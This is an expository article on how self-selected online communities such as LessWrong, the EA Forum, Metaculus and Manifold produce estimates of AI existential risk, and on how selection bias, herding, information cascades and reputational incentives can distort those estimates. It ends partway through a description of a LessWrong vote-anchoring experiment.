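# Self-selected online communities as sources of AI risk judgement

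## What online communities say about AI risk and how their views are collected

A few self-selected online communities, whose members chose to join and speak, have become regular sources of estimates of the possible danger from artificial intelligence (AI). Members of the discussion forums LessWrong and the EA Forum have argued about the subject for more than a decade, users of the forecasting site Metaculus estimate the probability of harm, and traders on the market site Manifold bet on it. The harm they consider is usually existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future.

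Estimates of AI risk depend heavily on who gives them. In March 2026, an audience at Harvard attended a talk and discussion about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median estimate of 70% after the event among the 89 people who answered a survey both before and after it. In the same month, Metaculus users put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, since updated). The paper gives a far lower figure, 0.38%, for "superforecasters", people with a record of high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments.

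The highest of these figures is about 180 times the lowest. Some of the gap comes from wording, because the Harvard question covered severe disempowerment as well as extinction and asked people to assume that AI development would go ahead unimpeded. The people who attend a talk on a book with that title are also not a random sample, even of people at Harvard.

### What the numbers mean

A percentage of this kind is a subjective probability, which expresses how strongly a person expects something. It is not calculated from past cases, since there are none. People in the field call their own figure for AI-caused existential catastrophe their "p(doom)". Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, puts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99% and the prominent AI researcher Yann LeCun at effectively zero.

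Two probability estimates for "catastrophe" may describe quite different events. According to the University of Queensland (2026), one large expert study from 2026 counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, which today means over 800 million people. A person could give the first a high probability and the second a tiny one without contradiction.

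Someone has to choose an aggregate, a single number that stands for the whole group's estimates. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are in order, and the mean is their sum divided by the number of answers. If five people answer 1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 80%, the median is 2% and the mean is 18.8%, mostly because of the one person who answered 80%. Most surveys and platforms prefer the median because a single extreme answer affects it less. But the median doesn't protect against a lopsided group. If the person who answered 80% brings two friends who give the same answer, the median rises to 10% and the mean to about 36%, even though nobody has changed their mind.

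### The forums

LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog where Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson and others began writing in 2006 about how to make one's beliefs more accurate. Yudkowsky moved to a new community site in 2009 and seeded it with the Sequences, a daily series of essays that attracted a large following. By 2015–16 activity had dropped so far that some users declared the site dead, and in 2017 a team under Oliver Habryka took it over (*A Brief History of LessWrong*). The site relaunched with new code and full-time staff in late 2017, according to the EA Forum's wiki, and the team became Lightcone Infrastructure in 2021. Readers have been able to vote posts and comments up or down since the site began, when it ran on code from the link-sharing site Reddit, according to LessWrong's old "About" page. A user's karma is the running total of votes on their contributions,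 and it also determines how much their own votes count.

The Alignment Forum is a smaller, more technical site. Lightcone also built it, according to EA Forum's *Lightcone Infrastructure*. It serves researchers who work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Anyone can read it, but only approved members can post there directly.

The EA Forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs it on a version of LessWrong's software, so karma works in much the same way. Its users discuss global health and animal welfare as well as AI, and many work for or donate to charities and research groups in those fields.

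A forum's overall opinion has to be inferred from surveys of its members or from their posts. Volunteers sometimes run surveys, such as LessWrong's occasional census, which is open to anyone who follows the link. The call for *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) describes its demographic data as "our best view into who's using the site". Respondents in recent years have mostly been in their twenties and thirties, and about half have worked or studied in computing. More often, outsiders read the most highly voted posts and treat them as the community's opinion. Matt Brooks tried a more systematic version of this for the EA Forum. He gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro model about a million tokens (word fragments) of high-quality forum writing and had it write a report on the forum's collective views. He also sorted the posts into clusters and ranked authors with PageRank, a method for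 finding the most important points in a network of links. Such a summary depends on how the high-quality posts were chosen, and it does not show how many members agree with any of them.

### Metaculus and Manifold

Metaculus collects forecasts as numbers from the start. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, the astronomer Greg Laughlin and the data scientist Max Wainwright founded it in 2015. Anyone can open an account and forecast without staking money. The wording of each question fixes in advance what will count as a yes. Once the outcome is known, Metaculus resolves the question and scores the forecasts. For yes-or-no questions, the usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0. Someone who gives an event a 70% probability scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better,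 and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

Metaculus's main forecast is the Community Prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. The platform has also computed a second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, which gives more weight to users with good past scores and then pushes the result away from 50% to correct for known human biases. Thousands of people take part, but most make few forecasts. Metaculus staff reviewed 64 resolved yes-or-no questions on AI and counted 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 users, an average of about five each.

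Manifold is a prediction market that Austin Chen and the brothers James and Stephen Grugett started around the end of 2021. Users write their own questions and trade shares in the answers, mostly with a play currency called mana. A "yes" share pays one unit if the answer turns out to be yes, so a trader who thinks an event is 80% likely expects to profit by buying at any price below 0.80. Purchases push the price up, sales push it down, and the site displays the price as a probability. Unlike a median of users' forecasts, the price moves further when a trader stakes more, and people who agree with it have no reason to trade.

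The displayed percentage is also easy to misread. One Manifold market, *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI*, stood at 69% on a few thousand mana of trading. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) The market pays out based on the next round of a survey of AI researchers. Traders thought it 69% likely that the median respondent would put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome above 5%, which is different from a 69% chance of extinction.

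### How the figures travel

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round of the same series of surveys, with answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. A treaty proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), cites the 2023 survey's finding that 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, supposing that AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks. The proposal presents this as part of a "broad consensus" that the threat is significant. It quotes the figure fairly, but the other 62% of respondents answered below 10%, so the median is also below 10%. Someone could still argue that a minority of that size justifies a treaty, but that argument is about how much risk to accept and does not need a consensus.

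Economists use the numbers as inputs. *The Economics of p(doom)* bases a scenario called "Nothing Ever Changes" on the 0.38% figure. It is one of several scenarios the paper presents before considering how much extinction risk a benevolent planner should accept in exchange for faster growth. The paper acknowledges that these inputs are "rough numerical guesses vaguely linked to the experts' narratives".

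Policy advisers have been warier. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written at the research organisation RAND for American policymakers, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use Metaculus and prediction markets for estimates of when AGI might arrive. They also name Metaculus among the organisations that could expand the tracking of AI progress. Yet they call the whole forecasting infrastructure immature, in part because too few forecasts have resolved to show how good the methods are. They advise using forecasts to decide which scenarios to prepare for, and not planning around a single number.

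### Why nobody can score a forecast of extinction

The shortage of resolved forecasts is permanent for extinction. No one would be left to score the forecasts if AI killed everyone, and otherwise a question about 2100 resolves three-quarters of a century from now, long after the decisions the forecast was meant to inform.

Even then, we would learn little from the score. If humanity reaches 2101 in good health, the forecaster who said 0.38% gets a Brier score of 0.00001 and the one who said 3% gets 0.0009. The gap is less than a thousandth of a point, although their estimates differed eightfold. Checking whether events that a forecaster puts at 3% happen about 3% of the time takes many similar questions, and there is only one human species to ask about. The Harvard audience's 70% is even harder to test because it was conditional on unimpeded development. If governments step in, that condition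 fails and the estimate can't be tested.

A trader who buys "yes" in a prediction market on extinction will never collect, even if they are right. The sensible trade is therefore always to sell, which pushes the price below what traders believe. Tying the market to a survey answer avoids this problem, but traders are then forecasting how researchers will answer the survey.

People may also forecast differently when their forecasts won't be scored. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 tournament in which specialists and superforecasters exchanged arguments for four months, with incentives to share their best ones. Neither group materially changed the other's views. The people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how high other people's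 long-run forecasts would be. Karger and colleagues think this is more consistent with people looking for confirming evidence when they are less at risk of an embarrassing score than with people weighing all the evidence. The near-term forecasts can be checked. By mid-2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's shorter-range questions, and the organisers scored the forecasts in Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

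### Where bias can enter

Estimates of extinction risk cannot be scored against outcomes, so they are vulnerable to biases in the group that makes them. These biases can come from who takes part, who copies whom, and who gains status.

The views collected from an online community depend on who chooses to take part. Yudkowsky's essays drew the early readers to LessWrong, and he is among the most pessimistic commentators on AI, so a high average estimate of AI risk there would be unsurprising even if every member reasoned well. This is selection bias, which occurs when the people who take part hold different views from those who don't. Surveys have a version of it called non-response bias, when the people who ignore the invitation think differently from those who reply. Grace, the researcher survey's lead author, argues in *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate how robust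 its method is. Self-selection can also bring in people who know more about the subject. Field found that the AI experts least familiar with safety concepts were also the least worried. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to learn them, and a survey taken at one time cannot separate these explanations.

Copying matters because the venues show people what others think before they answer. A Manifold trader sees the price before trading, and a forum reader usually sees a post's vote total along with its argument. Herding means moving one's own stated judgement or vote towards what others have already said. In an information cascade, each person reasonably concludes that the earlier choices carry more information than their own evidence and follows them, so their choice adds no new information. A hundred similar answers may then contain only as much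 information as a handful of independent ones. It is less clear how strong herding is in practice. The camps in the 2022 tournament held to their views, which is evidence that herding has limits, at least between people who start far apart.

Judgements from members with higher standing have more influence. On the forums, standing comes from other members' votes, which can reward insight but also telling members what they already believe. Users earn it through accurate forecasts on Metaculus and profitable trades on Manifold. Those are better credentials, but a good record of predicting elections or chip exports a year ahead is only indirect evidence that someone can judge the risk of extinction.

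### Groups for comparison

Putting the same kind of question to people recruited in other ways can help show how much these biases matter. Invited tournaments are the closest comparison. The 2022 tournament introduced in Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* brought together superforecasters and domain experts. The experts were chosen for their subject knowledge, not their forecasting record. The institute now also runs a standing panel that adds members of the general public. In May and June 2026, the panel's median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progress is rapid up to 2030, and a 2% chance if it is slow.

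Foresight exercises collect expert opinion without scoring it. In a Delphi study, participants answer in several rounds, see one another's anonymous answers and may revise their own. They can therefore copy one another, but anonymity hides the prestige of whoever answered first. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri et al., 2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts thought that if nobody acts to reduce risk over the next five years, 18 of the 24 are more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes, by the million-deaths definition. With pragmatic measures, the number fell to five.

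Citizen panels differ most from the forums. Organisers usually draw ordinary residents by lottery and balance them by age, sex and similar traits. The residents then hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. With a lottery, neither organisers nor enthusiasts choose who is invited, though anyone invited can still decline.

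## Theory: how selection, copying and reputation distort a group's estimate

Statisticians and economists developed theories of these three biases to explain election polls, passing fashions and economic forecasts. The theories are useful here because they quantify the errors and show which observations would reveal them.

### Who answers

A survey of an online community hears from some members and not from others. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the error that results, meaning the average among those who reply minus the average among all members:

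error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

The share of members who reply is f. The standard deviation of all members' estimates is σ, which measures their spread and is zero if everyone agrees. The correlation between replying and holding a high estimate is ρ. It is zero if members with high and low estimates are equally likely to reply, and positive if those with high estimates reply more often.

The derivation is short. Let R be 1 for a member who replies and 0 for one who doesn't, and let G be the estimate each member would give. The average reply equals the average of R × G over all members, divided by the average of R, which is f. Subtracting the true average of G leaves

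error = (average of R × G − f × average of G) / f

The part in brackets is the covariance of R and G, which equals their correlation multiplied by their standard deviations. R is 1 for a share f of people and 0 for the rest, so its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). The error is therefore ρ × √(f(1 − f)) × σ / f, which simplifies to Meng's formula. The formula is exact and holds for any sample, random or not, as long as people report their views truthfully.

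Suppose a community has 20,000 members. A fifth of them put the chance of AI catastrophe at 30% and the rest put it at 5%, so the true average is 10% and σ is 10 percentage points. If 4% of the worried members and 1% of the others reply to a survey, each group sends 160 replies. The 320 replies average 17.5%, which is 7.5 points too high. The response rate f is 0.016 and the square-root term is 7.84, so ρ is 7.5 / (7.84 × 10), or about 0.096.

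A correlation of 0.096 is enough to make the 320 replies in the example only about as accurate as two random ones. Meng calculates how many replies from a perfectly random sample would give an equally large typical error, and the answer is approximately f / ((1 − f) × ρ²), which here is 1.8. Doubling the response rates of both camps, to 8% and 2%, would bring in 640 replies, but they would still average 17.5% and be about as accurate as two random ones. (The square-root term falls to 5.5, but ρ rises to 0.136 and cancels the gain.) The error depends on how much more likely the worried members are to reply. If they were only twice as likely as the others, the average would be 13.3% and the replies would be as accurate as nine random ones. If they were ten times as likely, the average would be 22.9%, and asking one member picked at random would typically give a smaller error.

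The extra replies only make the survey look more reliable. The usual 95% margin of error shrinks from about 1.4 points either way with 320 replies to about 1 point with 640, but the survey's average is still 7.5 points from the true one. Meng describes this as "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". In the 2016 US presidential election, for example, Trump voters were slightly less willing than others to tell pollsters how they would vote, with a ρ of about −0.005. At that level, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, gave an estimate about as accurate as answers from 400 people chosen at random.

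The median is no better in this case. The median member's estimate is 5%, but the replies split evenly between 5% and 30%, so one more reply from a worried member would make the median reply 30%.

Meng's formula doesn't provide a correction, because nobody can calculate ρ from the replies alone. Everyone in the sample replied, so the sample contains no information about how people who reply differ from those who don't. *Big data, big problems* (2021) explains that researchers can calculate ρ only if they know the true average from another source. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) used official counts of COVID-19 vaccinations for this, but no official count exists of what LessWrong members believe about extinction.

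### Judgements that overlap

Selection shifts the whole group in one direction. Overlap between members' judgements does something different: it makes a large group behave like a small one. If people's errors are unrelated, averaging cancels them out, and a hundred estimates are far better than one. If the errors tend to run the same way, Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that the group is equivalent to a smaller number of independent sources. For n equally skilled people whose errors have an average correlation r, Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, give that number as

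effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

A hundred people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 100 / 20.8, or about five, independent people. A thousand are also equivalent to about five, because the formula can never exceed 1/r, which is 5 here.

Each person's error has a shared part and a private part, and averaging reduces only the private part. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, considers a panel of twelve evaluators who trained so similarly that their biases correlate at 0.9. They reduce bias only as much as 1.1 independent evaluators would. Averaging cuts their random errors to 0.29 of a single evaluator's, so the panel is much more consistent than one evaluator but almost as biased. An observer who saw only the consistency would trust the panel too much.

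*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports that human forecasters' errors typically correlate at between 0.1 and 0.3, compared with about 0.77 for AI models. At the human level, a hundred forecasters are worth between three and nine independent ones. Broomell and Budescu list much higher correlations between experts, such as 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, but these are correlations between the experts' answers, not their errors. Two experts who are both right also give similar answers, so agreement alone can't separate shared knowledge from shared error. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) compared expert panels' judgements with actual outcomes and found that agreement among the experts did not predict how well a panel performed.

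People's errors can correlate even when they don't copy one another. Broomell and Budescu attribute the correlation between experts to similar training and shared evidence, and they find that the correlation between the pieces of evidence matters most. Members of a forum who learned about AI risk from the same few essays would have correlated errors even if each reached a conclusion alone.

Diversity is the obvious remedy, and the diversity prediction theorem, an algebraic identity associated with the social scientist Scott Page, seems to guarantee that it works. The squared error of a group's average equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates. Suppose two people give an event probabilities of 10% and 30%, and it doesn't happen. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.09, which average 0.05. The variance of their estimates is 0.01, so the group's forecast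 of 20% has a squared error of 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) notes that the average can therefore never do worse than a randomly chosen member is expected to do.

But the theorem doesn't mean that adding diversity improves a group's estimate. If the second person had said 50%, the variance would have risen to 0.04, but the group's squared error would also have risen, to 0.09, because the new estimate would have been further from the truth. *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020) makes this objection and reports three guessing experiments in which diversity had no significant relation to the group's error. In the forecasts Reia and Fontanari examined in *Wisdom of crowds* (2020), more varied estimates went with larger group errors. The group beat most of its members less than 70% of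 the time, and its advantage over a single forecaster was modest.

### Following whoever went before

Copying can waste information even when everyone reasons well. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who decide in turn whether to adopt or reject something. Each has a private piece of evidence and can see what earlier people chose, but not why.

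Suppose forum members, one after another, publicly endorse or reject a claim that is equally likely to be true or false. Each member's private evidence points the right way 70% of the time. Ana goes first and has only her own evidence, so she follows it. If she endorses the claim, Ben can infer that her evidence was favourable. If his is favourable too, he also endorses the claim. If his is unfavourable, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and he tosses a coin.

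Cara goes third. If Ana and Ben disagreed, their evidence cancels out and she is in the position Ana was in. If both endorsed the claim, then Ana's evidence was certainly favourable and Ben's probably was. Even with unfavourable evidence of her own, Cara should then put the claim's probability at about 57%, so she endorses it whatever her evidence is. The next person therefore learns nothing from her choice. This starts an information cascade, in which everyone after Cara faces the same problem she did and also endorses the claim.

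Cascades start quickly and often go wrong. If the claim is true, the first two people have a 59.5% chance of starting a cascade of endorsement and a 19.5% chance of starting a mistaken cascade of rejection. In the remaining 21% of cases, the process begins again with the next pair. Overall, 24.7% of sequences settle on the wrong answer, and after ten people only about one sequence in 2,500 is still undecided. Someone deciding alone would be wrong 30% of the time, so a crowd of any size deciding in sequence does only about five percentage points better than one person. If eleven people voted in secret, the majority would be wrong 8% of the time, and with 101 people it would be wrong less than once in ten thousand.

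The order in which people speak also matters. If the first person's evidence is even slightly better than everyone else's, the second person should defer to them, and so should everyone after that. If the first person is 71% reliable and the rest are 70% reliable, the whole group is right only 71% of the time, compared with 75% when everyone is 70% reliable. Bikhchandani and colleagues conclude that everyone from the third person onwards does better if the first is slightly less reliable than the others. A forum where the best-known member comments first risks the same loss of accuracy.

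A cascade is also fragile, because thousands of endorsements may rest on the evidence of one or two people. A single new piece of public evidence can be enough to make people use their private evidence again, even if it is weaker than what any one member privately has. In a version of the model where private evidence is 75% reliable, 81% of cascades in progress at the thousandth person are correct. Ten public releases of information per thousand people raise that to 98%. If this reasoning is right, a community's settled opinion should sometimes reverse abruptly after minor news.

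Real forums differ from the model in ways that reduce the danger. Members can explain themselves, and when people see one another's evidence instead of just one another's choices, the evidence keeps accumulating, so a long enough run of contrary evidence changes the majority's behaviour. The model also depends on people having only a few options. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a proof that groups generally reach the right answer when people can choose from a continuous range, because small differences in their choices then reveal what they know. A vote on a post can only be up or down, while a Metaculus forecast can take almost any value between 0 and 1, so pure cascades should be more likely in votes than in forecasts. Experiments can test whether people actually behave this way.

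### Reputation and prizes

People may also misreport their beliefs, in a direction that depends on what they hope to gain. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) analyses a forecaster who wants to look well informed and one who wants to win a contest. Each forecaster combines the consensus, which everybody knows, with private evidence.

In an invented example, the consensus forecast for economic growth is 2%, a forecaster's private evidence points to 4%, and both are equally reliable. The honest forecast is halfway between them, 3%. An audience that believes the forecaster is honest can deduce from the 3% that the private evidence pointed to 4%. Once the growth figure comes out, the audience will judge the forecaster by how close that evidence was.

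But the forecaster expects growth of 3%, and so would like the audience to think that the private evidence pointed to 3%. A forecast of 2.5%, halfway between 2% and 3%, gives this impression. A forecaster who wants to look well informed therefore moves towards the consensus, even though nobody punishes disagreement and there is no earlier forecaster to copy.

A fully rational audience would expect this and adjust for it. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that forecasters then can't credibly communicate everything they know. In the simplest outcome, they can report only whether their evidence lies above or below the consensus. If the uncertainty around the 2% consensus has a standard deviation of one percentage point, the audience would read "above" as 2.56% and "below" as 1.44%. The forecasts no longer lean towards the consensus, but they convey much less of what the forecasters know.

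A contest has the opposite effect. Suppose one prize goes to whoever comes closest, and ties share it. Forecasts crowd around the consensus, so a forecaster who is right further from 2% shares the prize with fewer others. Reporting a number slightly further from the consensus than the honest forecast hardly reduces the chance of being right but noticeably reduces the competition. With very many contestants, the forecaster in the example should say 3.24%.

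*Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) combines the two motives and finds that forecasts are honest only when the motives balance exactly. The evidence from financial analysts is mixed. Two of the studies it reviews found that analysts exaggerate their private evidence in earnings forecasts, while a third found signs of herding in their recommendations to investors. Personal circumstances also seem to matter. Less experienced analysts herd more, and *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*, by Mitchell and Pearce, reports results from the Wall Street Journal's panel of economists that are consistent with independent forecasters making more radical predictions than those employed by financial institutions.

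Forecasting platforms use scores such as the Brier score to encourage honest forecasts. If a forecaster believes an event has probability q and reports p, the expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Reporting p = q makes the first term zero, and the second does not depend on p, so a forecaster who cares only about getting a low score does best by reporting honestly. Ottaviani and Sørensen reach the equivalent result in their own model: honest forecasting is optimal if the audience commits in advance to judging forecasters only by the size of their errors.

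The guarantee disappears if people want a good score for the sake of something else, such as a prize. Suppose a hundred people all believe an event is 60% likely, and the best score on that question wins a single prize. If they all say 60%, each has a 1% chance of winning. Someone who says 61% instead has a 60% chance, because they win whenever the event happens, and this worsens their expected Brier score by only 0.0001. Others can make the same calculation, so forecasts drift towards 0% or 100%. The score also does little to discourage small lies about unlikely events. A person who believes 3% but says 10% to fit in with friends worsens their expected score by less than 0.005.

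Extinction questions remove even that small penalty, because the forecasts are never scored. Marinovic and colleagues point out that if an outcome could never be observed, forecasters who cared only about their reputation would repeat the consensus among the people whose respect they wanted. On a forum where most prominent members are alarmed, this would push estimates up, while in a sceptical university department it would push them down. People may also misjudge the consensus, as the most worried participants in the 2022 tournament did, and anyone who leaned towards a consensus they had overestimated would overshoot the real one.

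All this assumes that forecasters know no more about their own ability than the audience does. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that the incentive can reverse if forecasters do know more. Better forecasters then have more reason to depart from the consensus, so a confident forecaster may exaggerate to signal ability. A startling p(doom) could come from either motive or from sincere belief.

### When selection and copying help

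Meng's formula measures how far the average answer of the people who reply is from the average for the whole group. Someone who wants to know how dangerous AI is needs to compare both averages with the best-informed estimate. In the invented survey, the self-selected average of 17.5% is closer than the full membership's 10% if the best-informed estimate would be 30%, but further away if it would be 5%. The two averages are equally close if it would be 13.75%. Which case applies depends on whether the worried members have learned more about the subject than the others or were mostly alarmed before they took an interest in it.

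More knowledge can also come with less independence. Broomell and Budescu report a formula for this trade-off by the psychologist Robin Hogarth. To illustrate it with invented numbers, suppose ten specialists' forecasts each correlate at 0.5 with the truth and at 0.6 with one another. Their average correlates with the truth at about 0.63. If ten less able people's forecasts correlate at only 0.4 with the truth but at 0.2 with one another, their average correlates with the truth at about 0.76. A community of well-read people could therefore be less accurate than a less knowledgeable group, though it would be more accurate if its advantage in knowledge were large enough or its members' reading varied enough.

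Copying can be defended in a similar way. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a review by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, acknowledges that learning from others can pool information efficiently as well as block it. In the cascade model, if the first speaker is right 90% of the time and everyone else 70%, the whole group follows the first speaker and is also right 90% of the time. A secret vote among eleven of the less reliable members would be right 92% of the time. If the first speaker is right less than about 75% of the time, the group would do better with a first speaker no more reliable than the rest. Deferring to high-karma members on AI is sensible to the extent that karma tracks being right about AI.

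*When is a crowd wise?* (2014) treats the choice more generally, comparing a group's average with the judgement of one member drawn from it. If every member is equally likely to be drawn, the average can be expected to be more accurate, even when the group is biased and its members' errors are correlated. The single member may do better if better judges are more likely to be drawn, which requires some way of recognising them.

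### What the theories predict

If selection is distorting a survey, sending it to more people of the same kind should leave the estimate unchanged, while getting answers from people who normally ignore surveys should move it. Forum operators could also measure ρ for things they already know about every account, such as its age or how often it posts. A large ρ for activity would be a warning that opinions may be skewed too, although it wouldn't show by how much.

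If people are copying, those who see earlier answers should agree more closely than those who don't, but not be proportionally more accurate. If an experimenter adds an early vote at random, it should still affect the total long afterwards. Copying should have a stronger effect on votes than on numerical forecasts, and a weaker effect where people explain their reasons.

Reputation should affect how forecasts relate to their errors. Where contest incentives dominate, forecasts should be too extreme, so that events rated 90% likely happen less than 90% of the time. Where people shade towards the consensus, forecasts should not be extreme enough. Finding that forecasts vary less than outcomes is not evidence of shading, since honest forecasts also vary less. The test also needs individual forecasts, because the average of many people's honest probabilities can be too close to 50%. Another check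 is to collect forecasts both anonymously and under people's names and see whether the named ones are closer to the local consensus.

The counter-theory is equally testable. If interest selects for knowledge, self-selected forecasters should beat randomly chosen people on questions whose answers become known, and the most engaged members should beat the occasional ones. If deference is sensible, the members whom others copy should have better track records than other members. If these predictions failed, the main reason for trusting a community's self-selected members over anyone else would be gone.

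## Controlled experiments on herding in votes and estimates

Experiments can test two of these predictions directly. One is that an early vote planted at random still affects a post's total long afterwards. The other is that people who see earlier answers agree more closely without a matching gain in accuracy. Watching a forum can't settle either. A post with many early votes may end with a high score because readers copied one another or because it was good. If researchers choose at random which posts receive an early vote, the posts with and without it are equally good on average, so a lasting difference between their scores must come from the vote.

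### Planted votes on news sites

*Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. It took place on an unnamed news site where readers vote comments up or down. Over five months, the researchers randomly assigned 101,281 new comments to receive an up-vote, a down-vote or no vote. The next person to see an up-voted comment was 32% more likely to vote it up than the next person to see an untouched one. This is a relative increase, so if 5 in 100 viewers would have voted a comment up anyway, about 6.6 in 100 would do so after the planted vote. The up-voted comments finished with average ratings 25% higher, and according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment* they were 30% more likely to reach a very high rating.

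The false down-votes had no such lasting effect. They attracted further down-votes but also extra up-votes from readers who apparently wanted to correct them, and the two roughly cancelled out.

A planted vote might change what readers think of a comment, or it might bring out a different kind of voter. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the team could separate these possibilities because it observed the same users many times, including when they chose not to vote. The team found little sign that up-votes drew in unusually positive people, and concluded that changed opinions account for at least part of the effect.

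The researchers detected herding in comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those on economics, information technology, general news or "fun". AI risk could fall into either group. Duncan Watts, a sociologist who was not involved in the study, wondered whether the difference between up-votes and down-votes was specific to a site whose users were generally positive.

The site didn't sort its comments by popularity. *Meta*, a LessWrong post about the experiment, points out that LessWrong did, and infers that early votes would matter more there. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) reports a similar experiment on Reddit, which also sorts by score. Between September 2013 and January 2014, a program picked a new post every two minutes and, after a delay of up to an hour, gave it an up-vote, a down-vote or nothing. Four days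 later it recorded the score. Across 93,019 posts, one up-vote raised the final score by 11% on average and one down-vote lowered it by 5%. In a parallel test on 96,486 comments, a down-vote cut the average score by 37%, but an up-vote made no significant difference.

Sorting probably explains why down-votes hurt comments so much more on Reddit than on the news site. Reddit shows only the top 200 comments by default, so in a long thread a single down-vote can push a new comment out of sight, and readers can't correct a vote on a comment they never see. Glenski and Weninger think visibility also accounts for most of the gain for up-voted posts. Some of what looks like copying is therefore the effect of exposure, since a reader who votes for a post on the front page may have judged it independently. The distinction matters for the psychology of voting, but less for an outsider who reads a forum's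 top posts as its collective opinion, because the ranking is distorted either way.

The effect was uneven. Most posts ended with a score of 2 or less whichever treatment they received. The planted up-vote mattered mainly for the few that became popular, and made a post 24.6% more likely to reach a score of 2,000. Among the 500 subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) with the most posts in the experiment, only 22% showed a significant effect of up-votes. But these 500 subreddits averaged at most 186 posts each, or about 60 per treatment, too few to detect an 11% change reliably.

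Asking forum members whether they herd is unlikely to help. Glenski and Weninger cite a survey in which Reddit users said other people's votes had little influence on their own.

### Running the same community eight times

Planting a vote on a single site can't show how differently the same people might have ranked the same material, because the site has only one history. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a music site and ran several copies of it in parallel. The 14,341 participants, mostly recruited from a website for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers divided the others among eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded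 each song.

In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular than among people who chose independently. Which songs became hits also differed between worlds. The best songs, judged by their popularity among the independent listeners, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Both the inequality in popularity and the differences between worlds grew when the researchers listed songs in order of downloads instead of placing them at random in a grid. Salganik and Watts (2009) found similar results with a very different pool of participants.

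Someone who saw only one of the eight worlds would have found its chart convincing, because the counts were large and listeners seemed to agree on what was good. Only a comparison with the other seven showed how much of that agreement was accidental. LessWrong and the EA Forum have each had one history, so nobody knows which arguments about AI would have become standard if events had gone differently.

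Early accidents have a limited effect on final popularity. *Leading the Herd astray* describes a 2008 follow-up with 12,207 participants, in which the experimenters inverted the popularity ranking so that the least popular songs appeared to be the hits. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs eventually recovered. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* also considers how a better option can overcome an early disadvantage. Recovery requires that people can tell which option is better when they try it, which is much easier with songs than with arguments about superhuman AI.

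### The LessWrong test

In February 2012, a LessWrong member noticed that the site's highest-scoring posts unusually often had a first comment beginning with "upvoted", and suspected that the comment was causing the votes. Another replied that good posts would naturally attract both. *LW anchoring experiment* describes a test by Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist and prolific member of the site. After publishing each new post, Gwern flipped a coin and commented from a second account. On heads, the comment said "Upvoted" and gave a stock reason such as "thorough citation of claims". On tails, it said "Downvoted", with a reason such as "rather obvious". The second account never voted on the post. Gwern invited other frequent authors to follow the same procedure, and recorded each post's karma a month after it appeared.

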